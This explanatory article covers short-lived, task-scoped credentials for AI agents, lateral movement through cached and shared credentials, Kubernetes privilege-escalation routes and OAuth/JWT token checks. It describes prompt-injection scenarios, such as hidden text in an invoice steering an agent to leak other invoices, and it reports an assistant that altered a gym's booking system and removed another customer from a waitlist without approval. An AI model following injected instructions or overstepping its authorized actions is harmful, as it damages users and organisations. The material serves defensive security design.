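# Short-lived, task-scoped credentials for AI agents, and how long-lived tokens and shared accounts help intruders spread

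## Credentials, AI agents and the advice to issue one token per task

A task-scoped token is a credential that lets a program do one job on one service for a few minutes. A credential is anything a program presents to gain access, such as a password, key, certificate or token. Security engineers recommend task-scoped tokens for AI agents, which are software in which a language model decides what to do next and does it through other programs, because anyone who controls an agent can use every credential it can use. The common alternative is a long-lived token, which works for months or until someone cancels it, often on an account that several programs share.

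### Where the credential enters

Suppose an employee asks an accounts agent to read invoice 4417 and post the amount due as a comment on the matching purchase ticket. The model receives the request and descriptions of its available tools. It writes a structured call that names the invoice-fetching tool and the number 4417. The runtime, an ordinary program around the model, turns the call into a network request, attaches a credential and sends it to the accounting service, so the model doesn't contact the service directly. The accounting service checks the credential and returns the invoice. The runtime adds the invoice's text to the model's input, the model picks the next step, and the runtime sends another request, with another credential, to the ticket system.

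In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) refer to each such call as a tool invocation. They argue that each action should be allowed or refused at the time of the call, and that issuing a broad credential at start-up settles too much too early.

The accounting service has to establish who is calling (authentication) and whether that caller may take the requested action (authorization). People often confuse the two, but an agent can prove its identity and still not be authorized to read the payroll.

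Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, with no further proof of identity. The issuer can limit the damage from a lost token by restricting its scope (the actions it permits), its audience (the only service that should accept it) and its lifetime (the time from issue to expiry). The issuer can also revoke the token, which makes it invalid before it expires.

An agent that needs to read invoice 4417 could use a broad, long-lived token that lets its holder read and change every invoice and approve payments until someone remembers to cancel it. A thief who finds that token in a log file can do all of this for as long as nobody notices. A task-scoped token would let the agent read only invoice 4417, only on the accounting service, and would expire ten minutes after issue. If a thief copied it four minutes after issue, they would still have six minutes to read the invoice,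 which is enough time, but they could not read anything else or make changes.

Programs usually sign in through service accounts, which belong to software rather than a person. If several programs share one account's credential, a thief who takes it from any of them can do whatever all of them could do. This matters because intruders rarely stop at the first system they compromise. They move on to others, which is called lateral movement. A credential's reach, often called its "blast radius", is the set of systems it opens, either directly or through other credentials found along the way.

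*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five counterpart agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes a hypothetical but plausible case. A company uses an agent to sort customer-support tickets and connects it to a third-party scheduling component without checking what access the component needs. An intruder compromises the component. The agent still relies on permission decisions it cached at start-up, so the intruder can call sensitive account-management functions that should require a fresh check each time. Because the agent is poorly isolated from the company's other agents, the intruder then moves on to those that handle billing and refunds.

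### Programs that choose their own actions

A service account suits a program such as a nightly backup, because an engineer can read its code, list every call it will make, and permit only those.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, distinguishes agents from conventional software by the input they accept. Conventional software works from button clicks and filled-in forms, each of which is "a clear, auditable grant of intent". An agent may get a scanned invoice and a spoken remark, or a long email thread with an instruction at the top. It has to work out what the person wants, how much authority they meant to grant, and which calls would complete the task. The same request can produce different calls on different days.

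In a small case from August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The agent also removed another customer from a waiting list, according to the Australian Signals Directorate (2026). This achieved what the user had asked for, but in a way the user had not explicitly approved, and the agent could not undo it. A token valid only for making one customer's bookings would have prevented the agent from changing the waiting list, provided the booking system enforced that limit.

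Since no one can list an agent's calls in advance, it is easy to grant it broad permissions. *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, part of AWS's design advice for agents, lists as a bad habit widening an agent's permissions whenever it hits an access error, without asking whether it should have attempted the action or removing the permission afterwards.

### Injected text and the confused deputy

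An agent's behaviour also depends on text that its user never wrote. The model receives instructions and data as one stream and cannot reliably tell them apart. In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions in material the agent will read, and the agent follows them. For example, the supplier who sent invoice 4417 might have added instructions in white type at the foot of the page to fetch every other invoice from that month and paste them into the comment.

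If the model follows the outsider's instructions, the runtime attaches the agent's own credential to each request. Authentication succeeds because the caller really is the accounts agent. Authorization also succeeds if the credential's scope covers all invoices. The outsider never has to steal or even see the token.

Norm Hardy named this problem the confused deputy in 1988. A confused deputy is a program with its own authority that someone with less authority tricks into misusing it. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a variant in which untrusted content gains the authority of the person the agent works for. Their example is an email inbox, which the agent needs permission to read but which may contain messages with hostile instructions. The inbox is therefore both something to protect and a source of attack.

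The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a scenario in a purchasing department. For convenience, an organisation gives its procurement agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses carefully worded requests to get the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. Detection is delayed because the activity looks in the logs like a trusted agent's ordinary work.

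A short token lifetime does almost nothing against prompt injection, because the agent holds a valid token when it reads the planted text. Narrow scope does help. If the token covers only invoice 4417, the request for the rest of the month's invoices fails even if the text has misled the model. But the agent must still be able to post a comment, so the token's scope doesn't prevent it from following an injected instruction to put the supplier's bank details in that comment.

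### Least privilege, from programs to tasks

Narrow scope follows from the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975. It holds that a program or user should have only the rights its job requires. Surapani and colleagues pair it with another classical rule, complete mediation, under which a system checks every attempted access at the point of use. They say that none of the principles they apply to agents is new.

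The principle of least privilege now applies to the task rather than the program. A backup program has only one job, so the program and the job need the same rights. An accounts agent might read invoices in the morning, issue refunds at noon and register a new supplier in the afternoon. An engineer could honestly use "least privilege" to mean giving the agent the rights that all its jobs could need, or only those the current task needs. Under the first arrangement, the agent has the right to issue refunds while it is reading an invoice from a stranger.

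Huang (2025) made an early case for task-scoped credentials in *Agentic AI Identity Management Approach*, an opinion piece for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association. An agent analysing medical records would get credentials for only the patients' records it needs, and these would expire when the analysis ended. Huang adds that such tokens make investigation easier, since each records its purpose, and that the security benefits generally outweigh the operating costs. That last point may well be right, but Huang offers no measurements to support it.

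Task-scoped tokens are hard to design because someone has to decide what a task will need before it runs. Suppose an agent opens invoice 4417 and finds that it refers to a credit note. The agent has good reason to read the note, but its token doesn't allow it. The designer could grant broader access at the start, which may again give the agent access it doesn't need, or could have the agent stop and ask. South expects that as agents multiply, people will face thousands of requests and approve them by reflex. The paper states that authorizing flexible agents in advance conflicts with least privilege. I think this is the most serious objection to task-scoped tokens, though it doesn't apply to short lifetimes.

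Short lifetimes also create a smaller problem. A long job can outlast its token, so the agent needs a way to renew it, and South warns that renewal must not undo least privilege. Anything that lets an agent renew its tokens all day is itself a long-lived credential that an intruder could steal and use.

### What the guidance asks for

The published advice varies widely in authority. AWS writes for customers of its own cloud. OWASP, a nonprofit known for its ranked lists of software risks, issued one in 2025 on non-human identities, such as service accounts and keys, and another in December 2025 on agents. The agent list includes an entry on identity and privilege abuse, which OWASP (2025) links to leaked credentials that let agents operate far beyond their intended scope. CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, released the six-agency guidance with its partners on 1 May 2026.

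*Introducing the OWASP NHI Top 10* (Skverer, 2025) explains that experts from five security companies ranked OWASP's non-human-identity list using breach data, industry reports and their own experience. They scored impact by the worst case, and prevalence without counting any protection already in place. A high rank is therefore an informed opinion about how bad a weakness could be, not an estimate of how often intruders exploit it.

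The table lists the main requests. Its OWASP entries rely on two secondary accounts, Aikido's *OWASP Top 10 Agentic Applications* for the agent list and Resilient Cyber's *OWASP NHI Top 10* for the non-human-identity list.

| Guidance | Lifetime | Scope | Identity | Stored secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | 15 to 60 minutes | The permissions one task needs, under a fixed ceiling | A directory identity for the agent, a role it runs under, and a context for each call | Temporary credentials in place of static ones |
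| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Until the job is complete | Exact resources, operations and timeframes | Separate keys or certificates for each agent | Replace static, long-lived secrets |
| OWASP agent list, from Aikido | Short | Permissions for the task, with a policy check on every action | An isolated identity for each agent | Treats keys cached in agent memory as an example of abuse |
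| OWASP non-human-identity list, from Resilient Cyber | Short, with automatic key rotation | Least privilege, with regular audits | One for each application or service, and for each environment | Secret managers and freshly issued tokens; no credentials written into code |

The agreement is real but looser than it looks, because the six agencies put their strictest wording in an appendix of prerequisites. Their main text asks for just-in-time credentials, issued at the moment of need, only "for high-impact or privileged actions". An agent that reads invoices all day on a standing credential could therefore comply with the main text while violating the appendix.

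AWS gives the most concrete advice of the four, but its design still keeps a broad role underneath the narrow tokens. The gateway that passes an agent's calls to tools runs under a single role with all the permissions those tools need, and narrower checks apply to each tool and each user. AWS also recommends restricting where a credential works, for instance to an approved network, so that a thief elsewhere can't use it. This addresses the bearer problem directly, without shortening the credential's lifetime or narrowing its permissions.

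The documents mostly go no further than recommending a separate identity for each agent or application. According to Resilient Cyber, one reason organisations don't do even this is that tailoring permissions for each identity is complicated, so they reuse one identity with broad permissions.

The American standards institute NIST has so far asked questions about agent identity and authorization. In a draft concept paper from February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment, whether identity data should last only as long as a task, and what could limit the harm after a prompt injection has succeeded. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026) in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*,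 the programme entry for a November talk on NIST's next steps.

### Four claims to test

"Use short-lived, task-scoped credentials" bundles together several pieces of advice that can succeed or fail separately. A token can expire in ten minutes and carry an administrator's powers, or open a single file and last for years. Pulled apart, the advice makes four claims:

1. A short lifetime reduces what a thief can do with a stolen token.
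2. A narrow scope reduces the harm from any misuse, whether a thief, injected text or the agent's own bad judgement causes it.
3. A separate identity for each agent or task keeps one compromise from opening what the others can reach, and lets investigators tell who did what.
4. An intruder who breaks into an agent's machine gains less if the agent stores no secrets there.

How much a short lifetime helps depends on how quickly thieves use stolen tokens. A ten-minute expiry defeats most thefts if tokens typically sit for weeks before anyone tries them, but it helps much less if attackers' software tries each one within seconds. An intruder who stays on the machine can also take the next token.

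Limiting a credential's scope depends mainly on whether a person or a program can predict what a task will need, closely enough to restrict access without blocking the work. Separate identities are easier to justify in principle, but they add accounts to manage, and they contain a break-in only if their permissions also differ. Giving ten agents separate identities but the same access helps investigators without hindering an intruder.

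A secret manager changes where secrets are stored but doesn't eliminate them. An agent with no stored secret must still prove what it is to get a token, typically through a workload identity, which the platform confirms while the program runs. An intruder who controls that program may be able to request tokens in its name.

Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims and are best considered separately. Design analysis can establish what a token permits and which requests a service will refuse, but not how people configure either. Controlled experiments can vary scope while holding the task fixed, though usually in simplified settings. Measurements and surveys show which credentials organisations use. Intrusion reports show what attackers did with the credentials they found, but a stolen token is often long-lived, broad and shared, so the report cannot by itself show which of those properties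 contributed to the damage.

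## How stored, shared and over-broad credentials let one break-in spread

Lateral movement works because each system an intruder takes over may hold credentials for others. Security researchers draw this as a graph, with systems as nodes and an edge from system A to system B if a credential readable on A gives access to B. An intruder who takes over A can reach every system that a path from A leads to.

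Suppose the accounts agent's machine holds a key for the ticket system. The ticket system's server has a database password in a backup script, and an administrator has left a session open on the database server. Nobody decided to give the agent that administrator's powers, but separate and fairly ordinary decisions created a short path from the agent to those powers.

How far an intruder can spread also depends on what each credential permits. If the agent's key can only post comments in the ticket system, the intruder can't use it to see the backup script, and the path ends there. The most dangerous credentials let an intruder control the next system, or at least see the credentials stored on it.

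### Measuring reach

Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, built such a graph for an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. They used 8.5 days of records from March 2007, covering 197,631 machines, 91,563 accounts and 62,725 security groups (sets of accounts that share permissions). Each of the graph's roughly 4.5 million edges represents control. A machine controls every account that has logged in on it, an account controls the machines it administers, and a member of a group has the group's permissions.

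They then picked 1,000 machines at random from those that somebody had logged in to and traced where an attacker could go from each. From 981, the attacker could take over more than 1,000 others. They calculated these paths, and a firewall might have blocked some in practice. The data also come from a single organisation, though Dunagan and colleagues expected many other organisations to be similar, because granting extra privileges is often the easiest way to get an administrative job done.

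*Enterprise Cyber Resiliency Against Lateral Movement* (2019) measures how far a break-in can spread with one number, reachability, which is the fraction of all machines that an attacker can eventually get to by using one account after another. The calculation starts from a table of which users can access which machines and a list of the machines the attacker already holds.

In 2009 Dunagan and colleagues knew of no such attack inside a large enterprise. By 2021 Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, in *Hopper*, described lateral movement as a common part of successful intrusions. They looked for it in 15 months of login records from Dropbox, the file-storage company. They treated a path as suspicious if somebody switches to credentials that are not their own and then reaches a machine that their own credentials would not open. For example, an attacker takes over Alice's laptop, logs in to a server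 as Alice, finds Bob's credentials there and uses them on a third machine that Alice cannot access.

The software built on this rule caught 309 of the 327 attacks in the records, with fewer than nine false alarms a day. All but one of the attacks were simulated, and the researchers assumed that attackers need new credentials to reach their goals. The result is therefore stronger evidence that software can recognise this pattern than that every intrusion follows it.

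### Cached credentials add edges

A cached credential is a usable credential left in memory, a file, an environment variable or a log. Single sign-on systems create them by design. In Kerberos, the login system that Dunagan and colleagues examined, a user logs in once, and their computer receives a master ticket that it uses to get tickets for individual services. The computer keeps the master ticket so that the user doesn't have to keep entering a password, but anyone who controls the computer can also use the ticket.

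The tickets for individual services are much safer to hand out, because a machine that receives one cannot use it to convince any other machine that it is acting for Alice. Audience restriction puts the same limit on modern tokens.

Logins make up only about 131,000 of the 4.5 million edges in the Heat-ray graph, or 3%, but they are the only edges that lead out of a machine. In this model, an attacker who takes over a machine with no cached ticket cannot spread from it, however many privileges the organisation has granted elsewhere.

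*Connected Components and Credential Hopping in Authentication Graphs* (Hagberg, Lemons and colleagues, 2014) describes the same risk on application servers, which often cache the credentials of people who connect to them. *The epidemiology of lateral movement* (2019) models the theft of one credential after another as a contagion on a real Windows network. The systems that spread it best are often unremarkable individually, so a defender who inspects machines one at a time can easily miss them. In the model, stopping remote machines from caching credentials and disabling remote logins by accounts that belong to a single machine could substantially curtail the spread.

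Administrators' scripts are a particularly bad source of cached credentials. The simplest way to update a thousand machines is to log in to each of them with one powerful account, which exposes that account's master ticket on all of them. An attacker who controls any one of the machines can then take over the rest. In 2009, Dunagan and colleagues proposed that the powerful account should instead create a temporary account on each machine, with administrative rights on that machine only, run the script under it and delete it. The temporary account is in effect a task-scoped credential. The researchers converted an existing script to this method with fewer than 20 lines of new code.

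Their software also searched the whole graph for edges worth removing. Over ten rounds, the researchers accepted 1,745 changes as feasible. This reduced the number of sampled machines from which an attacker could reach more than 1,000 others from 981 to 41. Simpler rules did much worse. Restricting powerful accounts to one machine each, which mainly removes cached tickets, left more than 770 such machines. Removing administrative rights from large groups left more than 500, and doing both left more than 240. Clearing caches helps, but an organisation that has granted too many rights will still have many attack paths, and the worst ones are hard to find with simple rules.

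Sometimes a single place holds credentials for many unrelated systems. SpecterOps' *Taming the Attack Graph* (2025) describes one such "credential watering hole" from a security assessment. It was a secret scanner, a tool that searches code repositories for credentials programmers left there by mistake. Its alerts gathered those credentials in one list, and the assessors needed only one type of secret from it to reach their objective. An agent platform that stores keys for email, payments, code and customer records also keeps credentials for many systems in one place.

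### Shared accounts merge what each program can reach

Suppose ten agents each need three systems, and no two need the same one. If each agent has its own account, the graph has 30 edges, and a break-in at one agent exposes three systems. If all ten share one account, that account must open all 30 systems. The graph then has 300 edges, though the agents still need only 30, and a break-in at any agent exposes all 30 systems.

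A shared account also hides who acted. At Dropbox, Ho and colleagues found about 42,000 logins that looked like clear cases of somebody switching to another identity but were employees doing ordinary work through service accounts, such as running a script that launched test jobs for a new version of the company's desktop application. To reduce false alerts, the researchers' software looked for accounts that belonged to no employee and that people had used from more than ten machines. After the security team confirmed that these accounts were not powerful, the software ignored such logins.

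That was a reasonable choice, but an intruder who uses one of the exempt accounts for a single login looks like an employee running a script. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend giving such accounts few permissions, on a specific set of machines. A powerful shared account is more dangerous. The security team cannot safely exempt it, so they still have to tell its ordinary use apart from an intruder's.

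Sharing a credential also makes it harder to revoke. Cancelling a stolen credential stops every agent that uses it, which may be one agent or ten. If ten agents share it, somebody must first find every copy, issue replacements and restart whatever depended on the old one, perhaps at night and without knowing which of the ten the thief broke into. The defender may be tempted to wait until morning, leaving the thief with access in the meantime.

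### One program's permissions can open a whole cluster

Kubernetes is widely used software for running programs on a cluster, which is a group of machines called nodes. Programs run in containers, which separate them from other programs on the same node. A pod is a set of containers that run together. Pods belong to namespaces, which divide the cluster by team or purpose. Programs and administrators read and change the cluster by sending requests to its API server.

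Every Kubernetes pod runs under a service account. If its author doesn't name one, the pod gets its namespace's default account, which has almost no permissions, according to the Kubernetes documentation page *Service Accounts*. Kubernetes also places a token for the account inside the pod unless someone turns this off. An intruder who takes over a program in the pod therefore usually finds a token, even if the program never needed one.

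An administrator gives the account permissions through role-based access control, or RBAC. A role lists allowed actions on types of object, such as reading pods or creating Secrets, and a binding grants the role to an account in one namespace or across the cluster. The token contains an expiry time and an audience but no list of permissions, so the API server works out what the account may do for each request. If an administrator gives the default account an extra permission because one program needs it, every other pod using that account gets it too.

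Kubernetes reduces two of the problems with shared accounts, although every pod using an account still has all of that account's permissions. Kubernetes' *Managing Service Accounts* explains that each pod's token includes the pod's name and unique number, so investigators can tell apart two pods that use the same account. Kubernetes has no specific way to cancel such a token, but deleting a pod invalidates its token without affecting the others. Services that check tokens without asking the API server will still accept the deleted pod's token until it expires.

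Kubernetes' older design was much worse. It stored a non-expiring token for each account as a Secret, the type of object in which a cluster keeps passwords and keys. According to *KEP-1205* (2019), the proposal that replaced this design, any service that received a token could use it to impersonate the sender elsewhere, the token worked for as long as the account existed, and any component that could read the account's Secret had at least the account's powers. Administrators can still create non-expiring tokens by hand.

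#### Node identity

Each node runs a program called the kubelet, which starts the node's pods and has its own identity. Under the rules described in Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization*, the kubelet can read the Secrets related to pods on its node. It can also request service account tokens for those pods, which it has to deliver to them. An intruder who escapes from a container and takes over the node can therefore act as every pod there. Restricting the kubelet to its own node's pods limits the damage, but how much depends on which pods the node runs.

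Some Kubernetes pods, called operators, manage other parts of the cluster and need broad permissions to do so. *KubeCap* (2026) describes recent research showing that an attacker who escapes from a container with excessive system privileges can misuse an over-privileged operator on the same node to create or change pods on other nodes. The attacker can then compromise the whole cluster from that one node. Kubernetes' guidance is to run powerful pods on few nodes and to keep them away from untrusted or publicly exposed pods.

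#### Why creating pods is close to administration

Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* explains that permission to create pods grants much more than the ability to run a program. Whoever creates a pod can attach any Secret in the namespace to it and read the contents. They can also run the pod as any service account in the namespace, and so gain the permissions of the most powerful one. If nothing restricts the kinds of pod they can create, they can request a privileged one, which bypasses the usual isolation and gives access to the node.

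Permission to issue tokens is more direct, because its holder can request a token for an existing service account and act as that account without running anything. If the permission covers the whole cluster, the holder can also act as the accounts of the most powerful operators.

Several other permissions have effects that their names do not suggest:

| Permission | What it gives in practice |
|---|---|
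| List Secrets | The contents of the Secrets, as well as their names |
| Bind or escalate roles | Rights that the holder does not already have |
| Impersonate users | The rights of those users |
| Get access to a node's proxy interface | The ability to run commands in every pod on the node, without an entry in the audit log |

Permission to create pods allows little more than running programs if the namespace has no powerful accounts or valuable Secrets and the cluster rejects privileged pods. The Kubernetes documentation recommends using separate namespaces for work that needs different levels of trust, and treating boundaries within a namespace as weak.

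RBAC can't enforce the rule about privileged pods because, as *KubeFence* (2025) points out, it controls access to a whole type of object and doesn't check which features an object requests. An account that may create pods can therefore create dangerous ones unless a separate check inspects each request. KubeFence adds a check that works out in advance what an application needs and refuses the rest. In tests, it lengthened cluster management operations by about 50 milliseconds, or 21%, and did not slow programs that were already running.

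*JANUS* (2026) gives an example of how little access an intruder may need. A company runs a third-party program that manages part of its cluster. The program's account can create role bindings, and the only role it can bind is cluster administrator. An intruder exploits a flaw in the program, reads its token and uses it to grant the program's account that role. The intruder can then read sensitive Secrets and, because the cluster permits privileged pods, start one that copies data from a node's disk.

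The example is hypothetical, unlike the July 2026 intrusion into a cluster at Hugging Face, but it relies only on documented behaviour. The intruder steals only one token. A single request creates a role binding that gives that token administrator rights, and the binding stays in place after the token expires.

### When a break-in keeps spreading

A little arithmetic shows how these conditions combine. The numbers that follow are an illustration and do not come from measurements. Let m be the average number of new systems that an intruder can open from each compromised one:

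m = credentials found per system × share that lead somewhere new × share still valid

Suppose each system holds six credentials, half lead to new systems, and nine in ten are still valid. Then m = 6 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 2.7. The first system leads to 2.7 others on average, those lead to about 7 more, and those 7 to about 20. The break-in can keep spreading, though it might stall by chance if the first few systems hold nothing useful. If every system holds exactly six credentials, the probability that it stalls is only about 3%.

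If only one credential in ten is still valid, m = 6 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. The expected number of compromised systems, including the first, is 1 + 0.3 + 0.09 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4. Most intruders would get no further than the first system they broke into.

The formula 1/(1 − m) gives the expected total only when m is below 1, meaning each step opens fewer systems than the last. Because the three factors multiply, a defender can lower m by reducing any of them. With nine in ten credentials still valid, cutting the number on each system from six to two, and the share that lead somewhere new from a half to a sixth, also brings m down to 0.3.

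The model greatly simplifies real networks by treating credentials as independent, so that one being valid does not change the chance that the next is, and by treating each as opening a different system. In a real network, credentials on one machine often open the same few systems, and the intruder eventually runs out of new systems to enter. Both effects make the spread smaller than the formula predicts.

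The average can also make a network look safer than it is. In the Heat-ray data, most accounts administered few machines, but a small number administered very many. The formula counts each useful credential as opening one system, but a cluster administrator's token may open hundreds. A network with an apparently safe m of 0.3 could still be lost entirely if one such administrator logged in to a compromised machine.

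### What a shorter lifetime changes

A token's lifetime affects the third factor, the share still valid. Suppose an intruder copies a token with lifetime L at a random moment in its life, and uses it after a delay d. The token still works if its age when copied was less than L − d. Since every age from zero to L is equally likely, the probability is

max(0, 1 − d/L)

The table gives results for two example delays, with one intruder's software trying the token after 90 seconds and another intruder getting to it after half an hour.

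| Token lifetime | Still works after 90 seconds | Still works after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 70% | 0% |
| 15 minutes | 90% | 0% |
| 1 hour | 97.5% | 50% |
| 1 year | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A short token lifetime works very well against the slower intruder. If each system holds six credentials and half of them lead somewhere new, hour-long tokens give m = 1.5, and five-minute tokens stop the spread completely. Against the faster intruder, five-minute tokens still give m = 2.1. To bring m below 1 through lifetime alone, the defender would need tokens that last less than 135 seconds, which would be a nuisance for any longer job.

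Suppose instead that the defender keeps the hour-long tokens but stores only two credentials on each system and limits their scope so that only a third of them give access to a new system. For the faster intruder, m is then 0.65. Scope and the number of stored credentials matter more than lifetime against fast intruders.

The formula slightly overstates the benefit of short lifetimes, because software often replaces tokens before they expire. Under the Kubernetes design, the kubelet starts trying to replace a pod's token once 80% of its lifetime has passed, which is 48 minutes for an hour-long token. If it succeeds promptly, a token copied from the pod has at least 12 minutes left, and the chance that it still works after half an hour rises from 50% to 62.5%.

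A token's stated lifetime can also be wrong. Kubernetes normally gives a pod a token that is meant to last about an hour, but some older programs read the token only at start-up and would stop working when it expired. To keep these programs running, the API server can extend the token's life to as much as a year while still reporting it as an hour. The proposal presented this extension as an aid to migration, but it is still on by default in version 1.35, according to Kubernetes' *kube apiserver*, the reference page for the server's options. The pod receives fresh tokens on schedule, but a stolen older token may keep working until someone deletes the pod.

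In configuration check 1.2.30, the security company Tenable advises administrators to turn the extension off. Tokens that users request for themselves can also last a long time. The default maximum is 2^32 seconds, or about 136 years, according to *Allow users to set apiServerArguments --service-account-max-token-expiration*, a feature request for Red Hat's version of Kubernetes. The cluster keeps no record of these tokens, so administrators cannot look up which ones exist.

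Dunagan and colleagues calculated how far an attacker could spread if every master ticket vanished immediately after login and no login they had observed ever happened again. Starting from 100 random machines, the attacker could still take over more than 700 machines within a day and more than 1,000 within four days in the median case. Even a very short lifetime gives limited protection because people keep logging in, and an attacker who is already on a machine can wait for the next ticket.

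The formula applies only to a token that a thief has copied and taken away, so it leaves out renewals, which *How Token Sprawl Creates Silent Lateral Movement Paths* (2026), an article by the security vendor Token Security, warns about. Short lifetimes help most with credentials that an attacker finds long after they were issued, such as a token in last month's log file or in a backup left on a public server.

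## How a single-task token is issued, narrowed and checked

The accounts agent has to read invoice 4417 and nothing else. Its runtime gets a token from an issuer, which decides what the token will allow. The runtime then presents the token to the accounting service, which checks it and returns the invoice. These exchanges usually follow OAuth 2.0, the standard behind the screens that ask people whether an app may access their account.

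*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how to apply OAuth and its extensions to agents. Its six authors, who work at AWS, OpenAI, Okta and three other companies, wrote it as a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. They propose no new protocol. They argue that developers working on agent identity often reinvent existing mechanisms, and that an agent can use the same ones as any other running program.

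### Proving which program is asking

The issuer first has to know which program is asking, which the runtime can prove through its workload identity.

SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity, gives each program a name such as `spiffe://example.com/agents/accounts`. In a typical installation, the runtime requests proof of that name from a service on the same machine. The service uses the operating system to identify the calling process and, on a cluster, the pod it belongs to. If these details match an administrator's rule, the service issues a short-lived certificate or token containing the name. The runtime also gets a new key pair, so it can sign messages to show that it is the program named in the certificate. The large cloud providers offer equivalents for programs running on their machines.

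When the risk is higher, Kasselman and colleagues suggest asking for more evidence, such as a reading from security hardware or a check that nobody has altered the software. The result can determine whether the program gets a credential and how long it lasts.

Ideally, a workload identity only lets its holder request tokens. Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping it separate from the authority to act, which the issuer grants only after checking the user, the policy and the requested call. Otherwise, the identity becomes another broad credential that an intruder can use everywhere.

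This works well when one organisation runs both the agent and the platform. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) explains why it is harder for a company that hosts agents for thousands of customers. The employee who creates an agent usually has no right to set up credentials at the services it will use, so in practice all of a customer's agents end up sharing one credential.

Carleton, who works at Anthropic, proposes that the customer's administrator tell the accounting service's issuer, just once, to trust statements that the hosting platform signs for that customer. The platform then signs a short statement for each agent, and the issuer accepts a new agent on its first request. The proposal is exploratory and consists mostly of placeholders, but it addresses one cause of shared credentials, the paperwork needed to avoid them.

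### Granting only what three limits allow

The runtime now asks for a token. It sends the issuer its workload identity, a token that represents the employee who set the task, the address of the accounting service, and the action it wants to take. A careful issuer compares three sets of permissions and grants only what appears in all of them:

granted = what the user may do ∩ what the agent may ever do ∩ what the task needs

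Suppose the employee may read and edit every invoice in her department. The agent's ceiling, set by an administrator, lets it read any invoice in the company but edit none. The task requires reading invoice 4417. If that invoice belongs to her department, the overlap is permission to read it. If it belongs to another department, the overlap is empty and the issuer refuses the request, even though the agent's ceiling would have allowed it. This stops an employee from using the agent to see invoices she couldn't open herself.

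The third set causes the most trouble. If the model writes the request after reading a supplier's planted instructions, the request may cover every invoice from that month. The issuer would then grant access to all of those in the employee's department, because the first two limits allow it. The runtime therefore has to finalize the request before the model reads anything from outside, or derive it from the employee's words alone.

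Kasselman and colleagues expect a planning step to turn the plain-language task into a list of permissions before the agent asks for access, but they don't describe the method in their draft. This is a large omission because the rest of the system only enforces that list. Experiments are needed to measure how well software can write it.

The draft sets a much stricter rule for the model, which must not have access to any credential, so that injected text can't make it reveal one. Some designs also keep the token from the runtime.

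### The fields of the token

The issuer's answer is usually a JSON Web Token, or JWT, which is a short piece of structured text with a digital signature. Anyone who holds it can read the fields, but changing any of them makes the signature invalid. A token for invoice 4417 could contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://issuer.example.com",
  "sub": "employee-2093",
  "client_id": "spiffe://example.com/agents/accounts",
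  "aud": "https://accounting.example.com",
  "iat": 1796374800,
  "exp": 1796375100,
  "jti": "c7d1-58f0-9a3e",
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "invoice",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "identifier": "4417"
  }],
  "cnf": { "jkt": "0Zc...A4I" }
}
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `iss` | The issuer. The accounting service uses this to find the right public key for checking the signature. |
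| `sub` | The subject, here the employee for whom the agent is working. |
| `client_id` | The agent making the request. Logs can then show both the person and the program. |
| `aud` | The audience, which is the only service that should accept the token. |
| `iat` | The time of issue, in seconds since the start of 1970. This one is 09:00:00 UTC on 4 December 2026. |
| `exp` | The expiry time, 300 seconds later, at 09:05:00. |
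| `jti` | A unique number for this token, which investigators can search for and a service can use to spot repeats. |
| `authorization_details` | The permission itself, to read one invoice. |
| `cnf` | A fingerprint of the runtime's public key. Only a program with the matching private key can use the token. |

The first seven fields are routine. Most real tokens have a looser permission field than this one, such as the single word `invoices.read`. They also have no `cnf` field, which makes them bearer tokens.

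### What the accounting service checks

The runtime sends the token with its request for the invoice. The accounting service then makes five checks:

1. It verifies the signature with the issuer's public key, which shows that the issuer wrote the token and nobody has changed it.
2. It compares the audience with its own address.
3. It compares the expiry time with its clock.
4. It compares the requested action with the permission in the token.
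5. It checks that the sender holds the private key that matches the fingerprint.

If injected text makes the agent ask for invoice 4418, the request passes every check except the fourth. If a thief copies the token from a log and tries to use it, the request fails the fifth check. If an intruder takes over the accounting service and forwards the token to the ticket system, it fails the second check. From 09:06 the token fails the third check for everyone, and the agent has to ask for another.

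Computers' clocks differ slightly, so the JWT standard lets services accept a token for a short period after it expires, usually no more than a few minutes. Two minutes of tolerance adds 40% to the life of a five-minute token but hardly matters for one that lasts a day.

The fourth check works only if the accounting service can process the permission as the issuer wrote it. If its software can only allow or deny reading all invoices, the number 4417 has no effect. An organisation can therefore buy an excellent issuer and still not have task-scoped tokens, because every service that accepts the tokens also has to enforce the narrow permission.

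The service can make the first four checks without contacting the issuer, which is fast but won't reveal whether the issuer has cancelled the token. If the token is instead just a random string, the service sends it to the issuer to look up what it permits. This requires an extra request, but the result is current.

### What each extension adds to OAuth

Basic OAuth expresses permissions as short labels called scopes. Surapani and colleagues point out that a scope such as `files.read` does not specify which documents the task needs, limit the number of calls or expire when the task ends. Four later standards address parts of this problem. The IETF published them between 2020 and 2023, so none was written with today's agents in mind.

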